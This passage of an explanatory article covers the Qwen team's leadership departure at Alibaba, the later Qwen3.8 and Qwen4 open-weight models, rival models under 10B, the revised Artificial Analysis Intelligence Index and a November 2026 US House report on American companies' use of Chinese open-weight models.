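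Unnamed sources told 36Kr that Alibaba planned to split Qwen into separate groups for pretraining, post-training, visual understanding and image generation, then merge these with other teams in the lab. An unnamed company source told Caixin that the aim of the restructuring was to spin off the Qwen team. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, also reported planned changes to the model teams and said that Lin had submitted his resignation on March 3.

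Reporters' explanations for his departure differ mainly in emphasis:

- **Loss of control.** Lin had pushed since 2025 to integrate the teams working on language, images, video and code, according to one of 36Kr's sources. The reported plan would have done roughly the opposite and left him with a smaller group.
- **A new arrival.** Alibaba had hired Zhou Hao from Google DeepMind, and a Qwen insider said that he reported directly to Zhou Jingren. Many employees expected him to lead post-training, but 36Kr reported that his formal role was still under discussion.
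- **Resources and commercial pressure.** Employees complained that outside customers could buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud more easily than the Qwen team could get it. Recode China AI adds that the company wanted Qwen to support its cloud business and consumer app, not just attract downloads.
- **A forced exit.** Rumors circulated that Alibaba had pushed Lin out. 36Kr confirmed only that he had submitted a resignation, which does not settle whether he felt he had a choice.

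The first three are compatible, since a reorganization can cut a manager's authority and computing budget at once. None of the reports shows which mattered most to Lin.

Alibaba had finished training the small models and uploaded the weights before Lin resigned, and a dispute over team structure could have led to the same departures whether the models were good or bad, so the timing is not evidence of their quality. The departures could matter more for later models. One investor told 36Kr that losing the group might delay Qwen by six months to a year. Alibaba released a new generation within six months, though nobody can tell how soon the old team would have done it.

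### Later open models

Alibaba first updated the medium sizes, with models such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It released Qwen3.8-27B on August 14. EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face’s Most-Liked Ranking* (2026) reports more than 13,000 likes for the model in its first month, about ten times as many as Qwen3.5-9B had after two months.

On August 26, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an early version of the Qwen4 design. It uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters per token, according to Constantin's *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026). It has about 14 times as many parameters as the 9B model, although Bloomberg called it "smaller" in the headline *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026).

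The largest open-weight Qwen3.8 model has 2.4 trillion parameters. Qwen lists it under a license of its own, not Apache 2.0. This doesn't affect the small Qwen3.5 models, whose license is irrevocable.

Qwen4-35B-A3B followed on December 4, again under Apache 2.0. It accepts text, images and video, and has a context window of more than a million tokens, about four times that of the small Qwen3.5 models. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that users can choose among four levels of reasoning or turn reasoning off.

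The "35B" in the name excludes two parts of the model. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, lists 20 billion parameters for n-gram embeddings, which are stored vectors for short sequences of tokens, and 2 billion for multi-token prediction. These bring the total to 57 billion, the size given on Qwen's Hugging Face page.

With 3-bit weights, the model needs 18 GB of memory and 20 GB of drive space. It suits a Mac with 24 GB of memory, but it needs more than three times as much memory as the 9B, which takes 5.5 GB at 3 bits. The model is fast on a machine with enough memory. One developer measured 123 tokens per second with a 4-bit version on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020.

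None of these models is smaller than 27B, and Alibaba doesn't appear to have released a general-purpose open-weight model under 10B since March 2. The small Qwen3.5 models are therefore still its newest option for a phone or an 8 GB laptop. In November, Alibaba promised more "small and medium" Qwen4 models. But 智东西 uses the same term for Qwen3.8-27B, so the promise may not include a model as small as the 9B.

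### Newer rivals under 10B

Other developers have released models in this size range. On September 3, the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, published six K2 Horizon models under Apache 2.0. *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists a dense 7B model for laptops and phones and gives its context window as 512,000 tokens, twice that of Qwen3.5-9B. The smallest of the six has 0.9 billion parameters.

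K2 Horizon is also much more open than Qwen3.5. Cornelißen noted at the launch that the promised training data was still missing, but the November paper *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) lists the pretraining data, training code, logs and intermediate versions among the published materials. Researchers can therefore search the training data for benchmark questions, which they cannot do with Qwen3.5.

The Chinese lab OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-2B four days after K2 Horizon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. OpenBMB's newest small model, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, exceeds the 10B limit in total size but uses only 2.8 billion parameters per token.

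It is unclear which model under 10B now leads. Xing describes the K2 models as leading, or competitive with, strong open models of their size on agent and coding tests, but these results are the developer's own. Artificial Analysis has tested the K2 7B, but its published articles give the model's token use and not its score.

### The current Intelligence Index

The 9B's score of 32 from March does not show where it would rank today, because Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27 and there appears to be no published version 5 score for the 9B. The table shows the scores of newer open-weight models.

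| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Version 5 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion, plus 22 billion in extra parts | about 3 billion | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 33 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B-A4B | 36 billion | 4 billion | 14 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 billion | 2.8 billion | 11 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 30 billion | 6 |
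| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | about 8 billion | – |

The 9B's score of 32 is higher than every score in the table, but it comes from an easier set of tests. The same model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 52 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, and 20 on version 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026).

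Artificial Analysis has dropped several tests that favored the 9B from its index. *Intelligence Benchmarking* now classifies GPQA Diamond, the long-document test AA-LCR and the telecom part of TAU2-Bench as "legacy" evaluations. Version 5 of the index gives a quarter of its weight to coding, including a test of whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's changes. Another 15 percent goes to scientific research tasks that models carry out through typed commands, and most open-weight models score below 10 percent on these tasks.

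Factual recall still counts for 15 percent, of which 10 are for correct answers and 5 for avoiding wrong guesses. The 9B got 14.7 percent right in March, with a hallucination rate of 82 percent. If the index is a simple weighted average and the updated questions are equally hard, it would earn

0.10 × 14.7 + 0.05 × (100 − 82) ≈ 2.4

out of a possible 15 points. Qwen3.8-27B gets 17 percent right, barely more, but its hallucination rate is only 29 percent, so the same formula gives it 5.3. Most of the difference comes from declining to answer when it doesn't know.

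The 9B's total also has a rough upper limit. In an article of December 2, Artificial Analysis places the MiniCPM model on the frontier of score against total parameters, which means no smaller model in the comparison matched its 11 points. The K2 7B must therefore score below 11, and so must the 9B if the comparison includes it.

Multiplying the old score by a fixed ratio would not work either. Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 52 to 20, and the same ratio would take the 9B from 32 to about 12, which is above that limit. A fair comparison would require running the 9B on the new tests.

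The newer small models still reason at length. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B uses 84,000 output tokens per index task, and the K2 7B uses 99,000. Generating 99,000 tokens would take 38 minutes at 43.5 tokens per second, the speed of the 9B on an M5 MacBook Air.

### The US House report

On November 20, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The announcement accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The report attributes the models' spread to low cost, easy customization and strong performance, and concludes that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that competes on price and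 performance.

Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. These accounts don't identify the Qwen models or their sizes, so they are not evidence that Airbnb uses the small ones.

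The chairmen want a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they also recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Another group of recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", fits the finding that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track. None of these proposals is law.

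None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. Airbnb and DoorDash had earlier told investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. In the portions it reviewed, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of the three had broken the law.

The concern about data applies least to models that run on a person's own computer. The committees accept that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when a company hosts the model on American servers. The 9B model sends no data when it runs on a disconnected laptop, but if the laptop is online, a program that gives the model web access or other tools could send data out.

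The report warns that Chinese models may differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary tests miss. This concern applies whether a model runs on a laptop or a server, because a hidden flaw would be in the weights. Downloaded models are also harder to track, because developers can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

Dependence matters more for some uses than for others. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months. Someone who uses the 9B only for conversation in LM Studio can switch by downloading another model.
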